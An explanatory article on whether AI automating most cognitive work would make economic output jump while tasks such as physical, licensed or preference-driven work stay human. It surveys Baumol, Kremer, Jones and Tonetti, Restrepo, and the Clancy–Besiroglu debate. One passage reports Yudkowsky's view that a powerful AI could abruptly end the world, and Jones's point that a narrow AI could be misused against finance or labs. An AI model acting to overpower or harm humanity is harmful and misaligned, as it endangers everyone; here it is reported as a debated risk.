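# Would automating most cognitive work at once make output jump if some tasks stay human?

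## The question, its terms and what would count as a jump

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to total output if artificial intelligence (AI) took over most cognitive work within a few years while other work still needed people. Output means everything an economy produces in a year, measured as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country or gross world product for all countries together. Some writers expect output to multiply within a decade or two. Others expect the remaining human work to limit output, so that growth rises by only a few percentage points or stays at its old pace. Much of the disagreement is about how strongly one kind of work depends on another.

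Suppose a house-building firm has 40 office workers, who draw plans, price jobs, order materials and apply for permits, and 60 site workers, who dig, lay bricks, wire and plumb. Together they finish 60 houses a year. AI then takes over all the office work, doing it instantly and for almost nothing. If the 40 office workers leave, the firm's costs fall, but it still finishes 60 houses a year because the site workers can build no more than before. If the 40 instead learn to lay bricks and wire kitchens, the site crew grows to 100 and the firm finishes 100 houses a year, two-thirds more than before. After that, further improvements in the office work would not raise output. The firm could still grow by hiring bricklayers from its rivals, but that would not add site workers to the economy as a whole.

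### Tasks, complements and shares of cost

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do to help produce something, such as pricing a job or hanging a door. A lagging task still needs people after machines have taken over most of the others. The Stanford growth economist Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026); other writers call them "bottlenecks". Reallocation is the movement of workers and other inputs from automated tasks to lagging ones, as when the building firm's office workers move to building work. In that example, reallocation accounts for the whole difference between 60 houses and 100.

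Plans and brickwork are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose office work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to site work. If σ is 0.5, builders use about 5 percent more office work for each hour on site, perhaps by planning deliveries more carefully so that the crew waits less. If σ is 0, they use no more at all, since a house needs one set of plans however cheap plans become. If σ is above 1, they increase office work per site hour by more than 10 percent. That might happen if clever design let builders order whole walls from a factory and do without most of the bricklaying. Economists call tasks complements when σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti assume this in their 2026 model of automation, and they explain that it makes every task essential and that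 even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. It is harder to establish how far below 1 the true value lies.

A group of tasks also has a cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. Office workers are 40 percent of the building firm's staff, but if they earn twice what site workers do, their pay is 57 percent of the wage bill. When σ is below 1, a task's cost share falls as the task gets cheaper, because people don't buy enough more of it to make up for the lower price. This has happened with computers. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) described their share of GDP falling from 3 to 2 percent over 25 years in which they spread almost everywhere. Software alone is about 2 percent of GDP, and Jones reckons that an infinite supply of it would make Americans only about 2 percent richer.

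### Baumol's slow sector and Kremer's O-ring

The economist William Baumol wanted to explain why universities, theatres and city governments kept getting more expensive. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), he divided the economy into two sectors. In the progressive sector, chiefly manufacturing, output per hour of labour rises year after year. In the other it rises only occasionally, often because the labour is itself what the customer is paying for. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, but a half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would not want that time reduced.

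A small example shows what follows. An economy has 100 workers, each of whom can at first make one unit of manufactures or one unit of services. Buyers always want the two in equal amounts. Productivity in manufacturing grows by 7 percent a year, so that it doubles about every ten years, and productivity in services never changes. Baumol's formulas then give these figures:

| Year | Output per manufacturing worker | Workers in services | Output of each sector | Growth of total output per year |
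|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 67 | 67 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 80 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 8 | 89 | 89 | 0.8% |
| 40 | 16 | 94 | 94 | 0.4% |

Manufacturing workers become sixteen times as productive, but total output does not quite double. It can never more than double, because even if all 100 workers went into services, they would produce only 100 units. Baumol's general expression for the growth rate is r / (1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is the rate of productivity growth in the progressive sector, t is the number of years, and K is the fixed ratio of services to manufactures, adjusted for each sector's initial productivity (1 in the example). As t increases, the denominator grows and the growth rate approaches zero.

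The effect reaches prices through wages. If factory pay and productivity both rise by 2 percent a year, the cost of making each item stays the same. An orchestra also has to raise pay or eventually lose its players, but its productivity doesn't rise, so its costs grow by 2 percent a year for as long as this continues. In the example, services go from half of all spending to 94 percent. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which activities whose productivity grows slowly take a rising share of spending and so hold back total growth.

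This result assumes that buyers insist on equal amounts from each sector. Baumol also considered buyers who spend a constant fraction of their money on each. In that case no workers need to move, and manufacturing keeps growing at 7 percent while services shrink relative to it. His extreme example was the stately home, which had become so expensive to run that even the wealthy were giving it up. A lagging task limits output only to the extent that people still want what it produces and have no substitute. Baumol conceded that substitutes sometimes emerge, as broadcasting and other mass media had produced something close to live performance with a tiny fraction of the labour.

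AI could move activities from Baumol's slow sector to his fast one, a possibility he had no reason to consider. He held that an activity's sector depends on its technology and is mostly not an accident of history. Yet the slow sector of 1967 included teaching and municipal government, and a large part of both is cognitive work. If AI can do that part, a good part of the slow sector becomes fast at once. The ceiling of 100 units is the same however quickly the economy approaches it, but the speed determines whether output jumps. Spread over 40 years, the climb from 50 to 94 averages 1.6 percent a year, which is too slow to count as a jump. If manufacturing productivity rose sixteenfold in five years instead, and workers changed sectors just as quickly, the same climb would mean growth of about 13.5 percent a year. The model would then produce a burst of growth before the slowdown it was built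 to explain.

Baumol's argument is about quantities of work, whereas Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is about mistakes. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of components. In Kremer's model, a product starts with its maximum value, and each task multiplies that value by a score: 1 for perfect work, or 0.9 for work that preserves 90 percent of the value on average. If ten tasks each score 0.9, the product keeps 35 percent of its value. If machines then do nine of the tasks perfectly, it keeps 90 percent, and all the remaining loss comes from the tenth. Adding workers to that task does not help, because the model assumes that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one. Skill at the task does become more valuable, since raising its score from 0.9 to 1 adds about 4 percentage points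 of value before the automation and 10 points after it. In the case of the building firm, flawless plans make a careful foundation crew worth more, but they don't help if the foundations have cracked.

### Why many tasks may move at once

Machines have long been taking over human work with no visible effect on the rate of growth. US income per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is not 100 million times as productive. On one reading, though, the economy needed all of these innovations just to keep growing at 2 percent.

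In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each automated a small segment of production and required expensive changes all around it. A general AI model trained with more computing power, he argued, gets better at many kinds of cognitive work together, so a large number of tasks could become automatable at once. He allowed that physical tasks might be hard for AI, which would leave construction and manufacturing expensive relative to knowledge work. Jones sketches a similar order, in which AI first does whatever a research assistant could do over a video call and later helps to design and control the robots that do physical work.

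Clancy answered that past automation has already tested this. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human computers, the displaced workers took up tasks that machines could not do, and growth stayed steady. But the simple model behind this answer allows an exception. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks of invention each year, the workers they free are just enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and growth holds at 2 percent. Growth rises if machines take over tasks much faster than that, or take over all of them. Near-simultaneous automation, in which many tasks become automatable within a few years of one another, is the fast case, and a century of gradual automation provides little evidence about it.

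Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how quickly AI would progress. Two published calculations of the economic effect give very different results, though both account for lagging tasks. An illustrative one by Jones, reported by Conversable Economist, has GDP rising by 19 percent if AI replaces all cognitive labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate a hundredfold rise in world output in a case where people still do a tenth of all tasks.

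### Levels, bursts and lasting growth

Two people who agree on the size of the gain might still disagree about whether to call it a jump. Suppose Economies A and B both start with an output of 100 and have both been growing by 2 percent a year. In A, automation raises output by half over five years, on top of the usual growth, and then has no further effect. A grows by nearly 11 percent a year during those five years and by 2 percent a year afterwards. In B, growth rises to 4 percent a year and stays there. A's output remains higher for about 21 years, but after 40 years B's is 480 and A's is 331.

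A has had a level effect, a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its earlier rate. B has had a growth effect, a lasting change in the growth rate. While a level effect is under way, it appears in annual statistics as a temporary burst of growth, like the five fast years in A. Erdil and Besiroglu use this distinction to point out that a large enough level effect, if it happens quickly enough, can push annual growth past any threshold even if the long-run rate never changes. Sceptics of lasting acceleration sometimes overlook this possibility.

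Most writers use a threshold of 30 percent growth a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, reached this figure by multiplying the world economy's average growth since 1900, about 3 percent a year, by ten. Output would then double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30, which Davidson called explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu tightened the definition by counting a year only if world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it then recovered to 95, growth in the recovery year would be 36 percent, but the year would not count because output would still be below its earlier peak.

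Definitions also differ over how long the growth has to last. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's wording, a single year is enough, so a burst can qualify. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu asked for growth at least ten times the average of the past century, sustained for at least a decade, which would rule out many bursts. Clancy pointed out that at the lower end of this definition, with income per person growing by 20 percent a year for ten years, a decade would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the old pace. It also matters whose output is growing. China, South Korea and Singapore have all had spells of double-digit growth, but they were catching up with richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

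In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different kind of test, based on whether world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected that it would, and called this "slow takeoff". The name misleads newcomers, because doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year. AI Impacts, a research group, cites a companion version in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one, which means annual growth of 9 percent before annual growth of 41 percent. It also checked the idea against estimates of world output through history and found two apparent exceptions. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, a period for which the figures are too rough to be strong evidence.

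The result of Christiano's test depends on how well AI substitutes for people. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers a world in which AI replaces human labour perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from one to three times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from 1/81 of human output to match it, and the total grows by a factor of 1.98. This is just short of doubling, so the slow doubling and the fast one arrive at almost the same time. If AI and human labour are strong complements, AI could improve for years with little effect on total output, which would then leap once machines learned the last lagging tasks. Besiroglu expects sudden spurts of this sort, as productivity that the bottlenecks had held down is released.

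Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively, so the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working back to the annual rate. The rate is the fifteenth root of the multiple, minus one. Moll and Imas (2026) calculate in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. By the same arithmetic, 30 percent a year for 15 years would multiply output by 51. Since growth would not reach its new pace overnight, growth in the later years would have to exceed these rates to reach the same level.

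The growth rate that a gain implies therefore depends on how many years the gain takes. A doubling over 30 years is growth of 2.3 percent a year, nearly the same as the American historical rate. A doubling over three years is 26 percent a year. Many outcomes between these would be a jump by the standards of any rich country but still fall well short of explosive growth. Moll and Imas's baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5 percent, near the bottom of that range. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones considers.

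### Capability and output

A jump in capability is a sudden rise in what AI systems can do. A jump in output is a sudden rise in what the economy produces. People easily confuse the two, and Moll and Imas wrote partly to prevent that. They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign of it. But they think it is unlikely to bring double-digit growth. A solved problem in mathematics adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses the result to make or improve something people buy, and doing that involves lagging tasks.

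Moll and Imas warn that GDP statistics may miss part of what AI does for human welfare. Measurement has long been a problem in Baumol's slow sector too. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a later assessment of the 1967 model, discusses how hard it is to measure productivity in services, where no one can count units as they would in a factory. If AI tutors taught children twice as much in the same number of lessons, measured output might well not reflect it. Erdil and Besiroglu define their threshold in terms of the figures that statistical agencies produce, under conditions no worse than those in today's leading economies.

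The gap between capability and output also affects safety. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Large economic gains come only once machines can do the vast majority of the lagging tasks, but harm can come sooner because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. In Jones's example, an AI that is superhuman at software engineering and little else might add modestly to GDP, yet a malicious user could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

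Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, goes much further. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Christiano's test, he predicted that growth would stay at around 5 percent a year until a sufficiently powerful AI abruptly ended the world, with no spectacular growth first. Part of his reasoning is about lagging tasks, though he does not use the term. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change almost nothing. He also said that a company could not put AI-driven cars on the road without permission from officials.

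Christiano argues that before an extremely powerful AI exists, a slightly weaker one will already have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky denied that having most of an ability brings most of its effect, since chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact on their surroundings. Neither argument rests on measurements of AI in the economy. But the more strongly output depends on lagging tasks, the less Christiano can count on an early doubling of world output to give warning. Jones, who shares little of Yudkowsky's outlook, also warns that the downside risks could come sooner than the growth.

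## Which tasks lag, and how long they are likely to lag

How long a task will need people depends on why it needs them now. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives examples of work that people will probably still be doing for several decades: rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate business deal, running a kindergarten class, sitting up at night with a confused dementia patient, and playing professional sport. An electrician has to work by touch behind old plaster. A negotiator needs judgment and the authority to commit a company to the deal. Football spectators want to watch people play. The law may also require a licence for the wiring and a qualified adult in the kindergarten.

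### Four reasons, and how much work each covers

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm, has estimated how much American work machines could take over. McKinsey calls any machine that does non-physical work an agent and any machine that does physical work a robot, whether or not it uses AI. Non-physical work makes up about two-thirds of US working hours, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* gives the reach of existing technology as 44 percent of all hours for agents and 13 percent for robots. Subtraction gives the remainder:

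| Kind of work | Share of US working hours | Machines could do | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-physical | 67% | 44% | 23% |
| Physical | 33% | 13% | 20% |

Lichtenberg (2025), in *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job*, points out that these figures describe what technology could do in theory, and only if firms reorganised their work around it. The figures date from November 2025, and AI agents have improved a good deal since, so 23 percent is probably too high for the remaining non-physical work.

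A task's share of working hours can differ from its share of pay. McKinsey's figures put the most automatable activities at about 40 percent of US wages. Jones and Tonetti assume, as a round number for a calculation, that cognitive work earns half of all labour income. Physical work would then account for between a third and a half of US wages. The share is a third if physical work pays the average wage, and half if Jones and Tonetti's assumption is right. It is harder to estimate the share for work that stays human because of judgment, law or preference, because wage statistics group workers by occupation and not by the reason a machine hasn't replaced them.

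The need for dexterity keeps more work human than any other obstacle. People walk, see and grasp without thinking because these abilities evolved over millions of years, and they are often harder to build into a machine than chess or algebra, which evolution hardly shaped. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Anthropic, the AI company, estimates that language models could in theory perform 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90 percent of those in office and administrative jobs, but it counts physical farm work among the many tasks beyond AI's reach. The dexterity lag would end with robots that can handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places for less than a worker's wage. People use Anthropic's model Claude for only 33 percent of the computing and mathematical tasks, so a good deal of work also lags simply because firms have not yet changed how they operate.

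The same person usually provides both judgment and accountability, but the two lags would end differently. Jones observes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Making those decisions is a cognitive skill that a better model could acquire. Accountability concerns who answers for a mistake. A client can sue the engineer who approved a bridge, and a more capable AI does not by itself change that. This lag would end when a developer or an insurer agreed to carry the loss for less than the engineer charges. The table gives a rough ceiling of 23 percent of hours for the desk work involved, assuming that judgment, accountability and the wish for human contact explain everything agents could not do in 2025. Those hours would account for about the same share of labour cost if they pay the average wage.

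Legal requirements can keep tasks human across the table's categories. A contract that a machine could draft but only a lawyer may sign falls within the 44 percent, because McKinsey counted what was technically possible. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy lists American examples: car makers usually have to sell through a dealer, builders need planning permission and environmental assessments, drug companies need clinical trials, and doctors, accountants, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. A machine could probably do the car dealer's work today. However capable AI becomes, lags of this kind last until a legislature or regulator changes the rules, which could happen quickly or long after the technical reason for them has gone.

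Customers' preference for people is the least predictable of the four. People still pay to go to concerts and plays, even though recordings of the best performances ever given cost almost nothing. Many also prefer to study in a classroom, although remote teaching is more convenient. Clancy suggests that voters might likewise insist on human politicians and judges. Such a lag would end only if tastes changed, or if human work became so much more expensive than automated work that most customers stopped paying for it.

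Many tasks lag for several reasons at once. A kindergarten teacher lifts and comforts children, decides which quarrels to ignore, fills a position required by staffing rules, and reassures parents who would not leave a four-year-old with a machine. Such work stays human until all of these reasons are gone, so a forecast of robot dexterity gives only the earliest date at which it could be automated.

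### Restrepo's test of whether a lag matters

A task can remain unautomated forever without limiting growth in output. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of the work stays fixed and its value stays moderate.

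If an economy became a thousand times larger while the work of running power stations stayed the same, electricity would become ruinously expensive. If novel writing stayed the same instead, readers would want more novels, but the shortage would not be an emergency. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivery, policing, science and decision making. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and, he suspects, academic economics. He grants that the boundary depends on what future people want and the problems they face.

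By this test, most of what customers want from a human specifically, such as sport and live music, looks supplementary, so the preference likely to last longest might matter least for growth. Most heavy physical work looks like a bottleneck. A legal requirement matters as much as the work it protects. A rule that keeps new power stations waiting ten years for a permit could cost the economy a great deal, while a rule that only people may cut hair costs it little. Judicial work seems misplaced in Restrepo's list, since an economy a thousand times larger would presumably have more disputes, and firms that could not settle them would hesitate to sign contracts.

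Restrepo then argues that the economy will eventually automate every bottleneck. He assumes that the total supply of computing power, or compute, grows without limit, and that artificial general intelligence arrives, which he defines as knowing how to reproduce any kind of human work with a finite amount of compute. Suppose bricklaying is a bottleneck and people still do all of it. As compute grows, everything else expands and an extra hour of bricklaying becomes more valuable, but the compute needed to reproduce that hour stays the same. If it takes 1,000 units of compute, each of which could earn a dollar elsewhere, machines start laying bricks once an hour of the work is worth more than $1,000. The value of that hour rises without limit as long as bricklaying stays scarce, so it eventually passes $1,000.

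In David Ricardo's theory of trade, a poor country keeps the industries it is relatively best at when it trades with a rich one. Restrepo argues that this doesn't mean people would keep some work to themselves, because the theory never required both sides to specialise. When one partner is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. People can go on laying bricks beside the machines, but they earn only the value of the compute they save. From then on, output grows as fast as compute does, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

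Physical and social tasks are the obvious exceptions, and Restrepo addresses both in his premises. He assumes that computers can control machinery where a task needs it, and he includes the necessary energy in "compute". For social tasks, he assumes that quantity can make up for quality. An AI therapist might lack a human touch, but it would know the patient completely, never tire and be available at any hour. He doubts that many parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because no human had made it. Some patients surely would insist on a person, at least for the talking. The argument still shows that insisting on a person can mean giving up other benefits, and few surveys ask people how much they would give up.

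A proof about what happens eventually does not establish how long tasks will lag. Restrepo describes two possible transitions. When compute is scarce, engineers know how to automate a task long before it is worth the cost, and machines take over gradually within each occupation, starting with the tasks that need the least computation. When algorithms are scarce, compute is plentiful and a task is automated as soon as someone discovers how, so wages and output move suddenly. A jump is much more likely in the second case. Restrepo quotes estimates of about 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. By those estimates, all the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so compute would stay scarce for a long time unless AI could do human work with far less computation than a brain uses.

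### Could physical bottlenecks resist?

Marc Bara of the Esade business school in Barcelona disputes the premise about physical work. His paper *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks take enormously more compute to automate than cognitive ones, and that some can't be automated with any amount of compute because a robot needs energy and has to react in real time. In his model, if even one essential physical task can't be automated, people keep a fixed share of national income however much compute there is.

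Bara presents this as relaxing an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo's model already gives each task its own cost. Bara's result comes from allowing an infinite cost or from capping the supply of compute, and he acknowledges that machines eventually take over if the cost is finite and compute keeps growing. An infinite cost is hard to believe for a job that people already do with ordinary strength and a normal diet, though a very long delay is easier to believe.

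In Bara's numerical example, reproducing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. This 80-year gap depends heavily on the growth rate. If compute doubled every year, the gap would shrink to 23 years, and better robot software would shorten it further. Bara calls the inputs rough estimates, and his figures for cognitive work refer to GPT-4, a model from 2023.

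Under Bara's growth formula, output in the example grows at half the rate of compute during those 80 years, or about 10 percent a year, even if the number of physical workers and their productivity never change. This happens because he sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at exactly 1, so more cognitive work can always make up for some of the missing physical work. Physical work still counts as a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition, because its value rises without limit, so a bottleneck in his sense can still allow very rapid growth.

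### What seventy years of automation show

Past automation gives some evidence of how fast lagging tasks disappear. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. No statistical agency collects such figures, so the two economists used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches and summarises sources, to go through the literature on each industry.

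They first asked the language model for a list of 100 to 150 essential tasks in a sector, such as attaching tyres or managing the factory in car making. Each task had to have existed in 1950 and be something people could in principle do. Then they asked the model whether machines did each task in one year of each decade, with a percentage for tasks machines did only in part. The automated share is the average over all tasks, weighted equally.

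The 81 percent sounds high because tasks stay on the list after people stop doing them. In the model, the whole private workforce now works on the remaining 19 percent. The list also leaves out jobs that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new way of doing an old task, as when a farmer tills the soil with an ox, then a tractor, then a satellite-guided tractor.

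These shares imply that machines take over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace the remainder would halve roughly every 40 years, and people would still be doing nearly a tenth of all tasks in the 2060s. In the computer industry the rate has been 4.2 percent, which halves the remainder in about 16 years. Both rates are far slower than the near-simultaneous automation that would make output jump.

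Jones and Tonetti then ask how much of past growth depended on machines moving into new tasks. They measure growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and divide it like this:

productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of costs × how much faster machines improve than people)

For US private business since 1950, the baseline is about −0.1 percent a year, machines' share of costs averages 35 percent, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying the share by the 3.6 points and adding the baseline gives the 1.2 percent a year in the official statistics, nearly all of which comes from machines getting better.

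Suppose machines had been limited since 1950 to the tasks they already did. Harvesters could have kept improving, but no machine could have taken over typing or spot-welding. The machines' share of costs would have shrunk as their work became cheaper, as it has for computers, and by 2023 it would have been almost zero instead of the actual 42 percent. Even rapid improvement in machines would then have added almost nothing to productivity growth, because the improvement is multiplied by that share. Jones and Tonetti find that productivity growth would have been about 1 percentage point a year lower, a loss of at least 87 percent. When they fix the list of tasks in 1987 instead, the losses have less time to build up, and over the next 30 years they are 57 percent in car making and 20 percent in computers.

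The 87 percent depends on uncertain assumptions, including the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. With 0.1 the loss falls to 57 percent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have declined after 1950. The loss is larger when tasks are easier to substitute because the method then attributes more of the measured growth to automation and less to everything else. It calculates the productivity gain from moving workers onto fewer tasks as the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), which is 1.9 points a year when σ is 0.1 and 3.4 points when it is 0.5.

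The language model's labels matter even more. If the true rate of automation was half of what the model estimated, the advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case, but by their equation automation could then have contributed only about 0.04 points a year. In their January 2026 draft, where they put the loss at "essentially all" of productivity growth, they warned that the ChatGPT estimates were the least reliable part of their results, and by March they still had no margin of error for those estimates.

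The mechanism is more reliable than the number. Improving existing machines raises output less and less as their share of costs falls, so continued growth has depended on automating new tasks. AI that kept getting better at cognitive work but never took on other work would repeat the 1950 experiment, because no new tasks would be automated. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if some tasks are never automated, growth eventually slows to the pace at which people improve.

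### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy and Besiroglu agree on much of the theory but disagree about how long the lags will last. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI's spread from task to task. Besiroglu expects people with a lot of money at stake to clear most of those bottlenecks within decades.

Some of Clancy's bottlenecks are not human tasks. Crops take a season to grow, and a drug trial has to wait while the disease runs its course. An AI with a robot body might have to learn a trade at the speed of an apprentice, because it can get the information it needs only by doing the work. Rare materials may run short. In politics, advertising and patent disputes, each side might use its AI mainly to cancel out the other's, so that much more thinking produces no more output.

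Clancy's case rests on the number of obstacles, and he does not claim that any one of them would stop explosive growth. Suppose an industry faces five obstacles, each with an 80 percent chance of being removed within ten years. The chance that all five are removed in that time is only 33 percent. This assumes the obstacles are independent, which favours Clancy's argument, since a government determined to have AI hospitals might change the licensing, liability and data rules together. He also expects the obstructed industries to end up as most of the economy because of the Baumol effect.

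Besiroglu replies that people accept waiting times because avoiding them is expensive. A rocket company now launches one design and, after it explodes, launches an improved one the next year. With far more money and a thousand times more research effort, it could launch dozens of designs at once. It could also replace some tests with simulations and plan the rest so that it learns more from them. This argument is persuasive for rockets, where each trial is short and the expense is in the hardware. It is less persuasive for a medicine whose makers want to know how many patients are alive after five years, because treating more patients at once does not shorten the five years.

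Besiroglu sets a demanding standard for claims about scarce materials. The material must be vital to the economy, it must have no substitute, even with advanced technology, and even a huge effort must fail to raise its supply about tenfold. Clancy offers no material that clearly meets all three conditions.

They are furthest apart on regulation. Besiroglu accepts that the law will probably keep AI out of some services, including medicine and legal practice. But he estimates that the cost of training a given model falls by 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a government trying to prevent it would have to watch almost everybody. He adds that the gains would give people an enormous incentive to remove or evade restrictions. The owners of AI might also shape the rules as workers lost their bargaining power,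 which he regards as unfortunate.

The falling cost of training is a good argument against bans on building AI, but a weaker one against rules about using it. A hobbyist with a medical model still cannot bill an insurer for surgery, and a court can refuse an AI-written document without knowing who has a model at home. Clancy also points out that Besiroglu's political argument assumes AI has already become very powerful, which the bottlenecks might prevent. Besiroglu concedes that there are too many unknowns about regulation to be confident either way.

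### Rising pay as a reason to automate

Both men expect the remaining tasks to become more expensive, which would increase the incentive to automate them. Once on-site wages make up most of the cost of a house, for example, a machine that replaces bricklayers has a larger market. Jones likewise says that weak links are scarce and earn high returns, and he gives radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

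Clancy answers that this incentive is not new, since American wages and research spending both rose during the twentieth century without any acceleration. Besiroglu responds that automation used to depend on engineers' ideas, whereas a company that wants more of it from AI can buy more chips. He expects the world to have enough compute to automate 90 percent of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20 percent. That forecast depends on compute being the main obstacle to automating the last tasks, which is plausible for tasks that need robot control but plainly wrong for tasks that a licensing law reserves for people.

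Pay may also rise less than this reasoning suggests. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models people who lose cognitive work to AI as having to look for jobs in other occupations. If many of them retrain as electricians, electricians' wages rise more slowly, and so does the reward for inventing a machine to replace them. This reallocation of workers raises output in the short run, but it would then prolong the lag.

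High pay can even strengthen a legal lag, because people whose licences become more valuable have more reason to lobby to keep the licensing rules. Clancy expects the industries with the most entrenched interest groups to be among the last to change. Money is most effective at solving engineering problems, so how long tasks lag depends heavily on robots.

### Would general-purpose robots end the lag?

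The blog Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots, which could learn most manual jobs as a person can, around the end of this decade. It attributes nearly all of the difference between its growth forecast and Jones's to this prediction. In the blog's view, AI became a general learner about ten years ago, but the change does not yet appear in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. The blog argues that robot software now mainly needs more compute and training data, and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. It expects that by about 2030 machines would be more productive than people at every task on Jones and Tonetti's list that growth requires.

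Bayesian Investor allows that dementia care and sport might stay human, but argues that nobody needs them to expand an industrial empire. This is Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. If the argument is right, the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks would hardly matter after 2030, because the remaining limits, such as energy, would no longer involve human labour.

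The evidence for the date is thin. Part of it is rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, which Bayesian Investor assumes will carry over to physical work. Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that assumption. The rest is two research systems, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, in which robots learned skills that need dexterity. They suggest that software can compensate for clumsy hardware, but they don't establish what a robot costs per hour of useful work, how often it fails in an unfamiliar building, or how many firms use one. The forecast depends on all three. McKinsey's figure for robots, 13 percent of US working hours, covers every kind of machine that does physical work, including many with no general ability.

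Price may be the easiest of the three to get right. A robot that costs 100,000 dollars, lasts five years and works 4,000 hours a year would cost 5 dollars an hour before electricity and repairs. If it is half as fast as a person, that comes to 10 dollars for each hour of human work it replaces, which most American employers would pay. But if it fails twice a day and a technician has to come each time, the technician's work becomes the lagging task.

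Self-driving cars suggest that making robots reliable could take a long time. Jones notes that they are still spreading more than 20 years after robot vehicles completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. This is despite driving being a single physical task, done on surfaces built for it, with a very large market waiting. Car makers also needed permission from regulators, so reliability was not the only cause of the delay. A robot with a general ability to learn might avoid most of this delay, because it could apply lessons from one job to the next, but it would face far more variety than a car does on a road.

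A successful robot design still has to be manufactured. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects that robots will eventually build more robots, so human labour would no longer limit physical production. People would still have to help build the first sophisticated robots, so growth would start relatively gradually. If a country needed 25 million robots to take over its manual work and made one million a year, the transition would take 25 years. If robots helped expand the factories and production doubled every year, starting from one million in the first year, it would take about five years.

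## How far other work can make up for a lagging task

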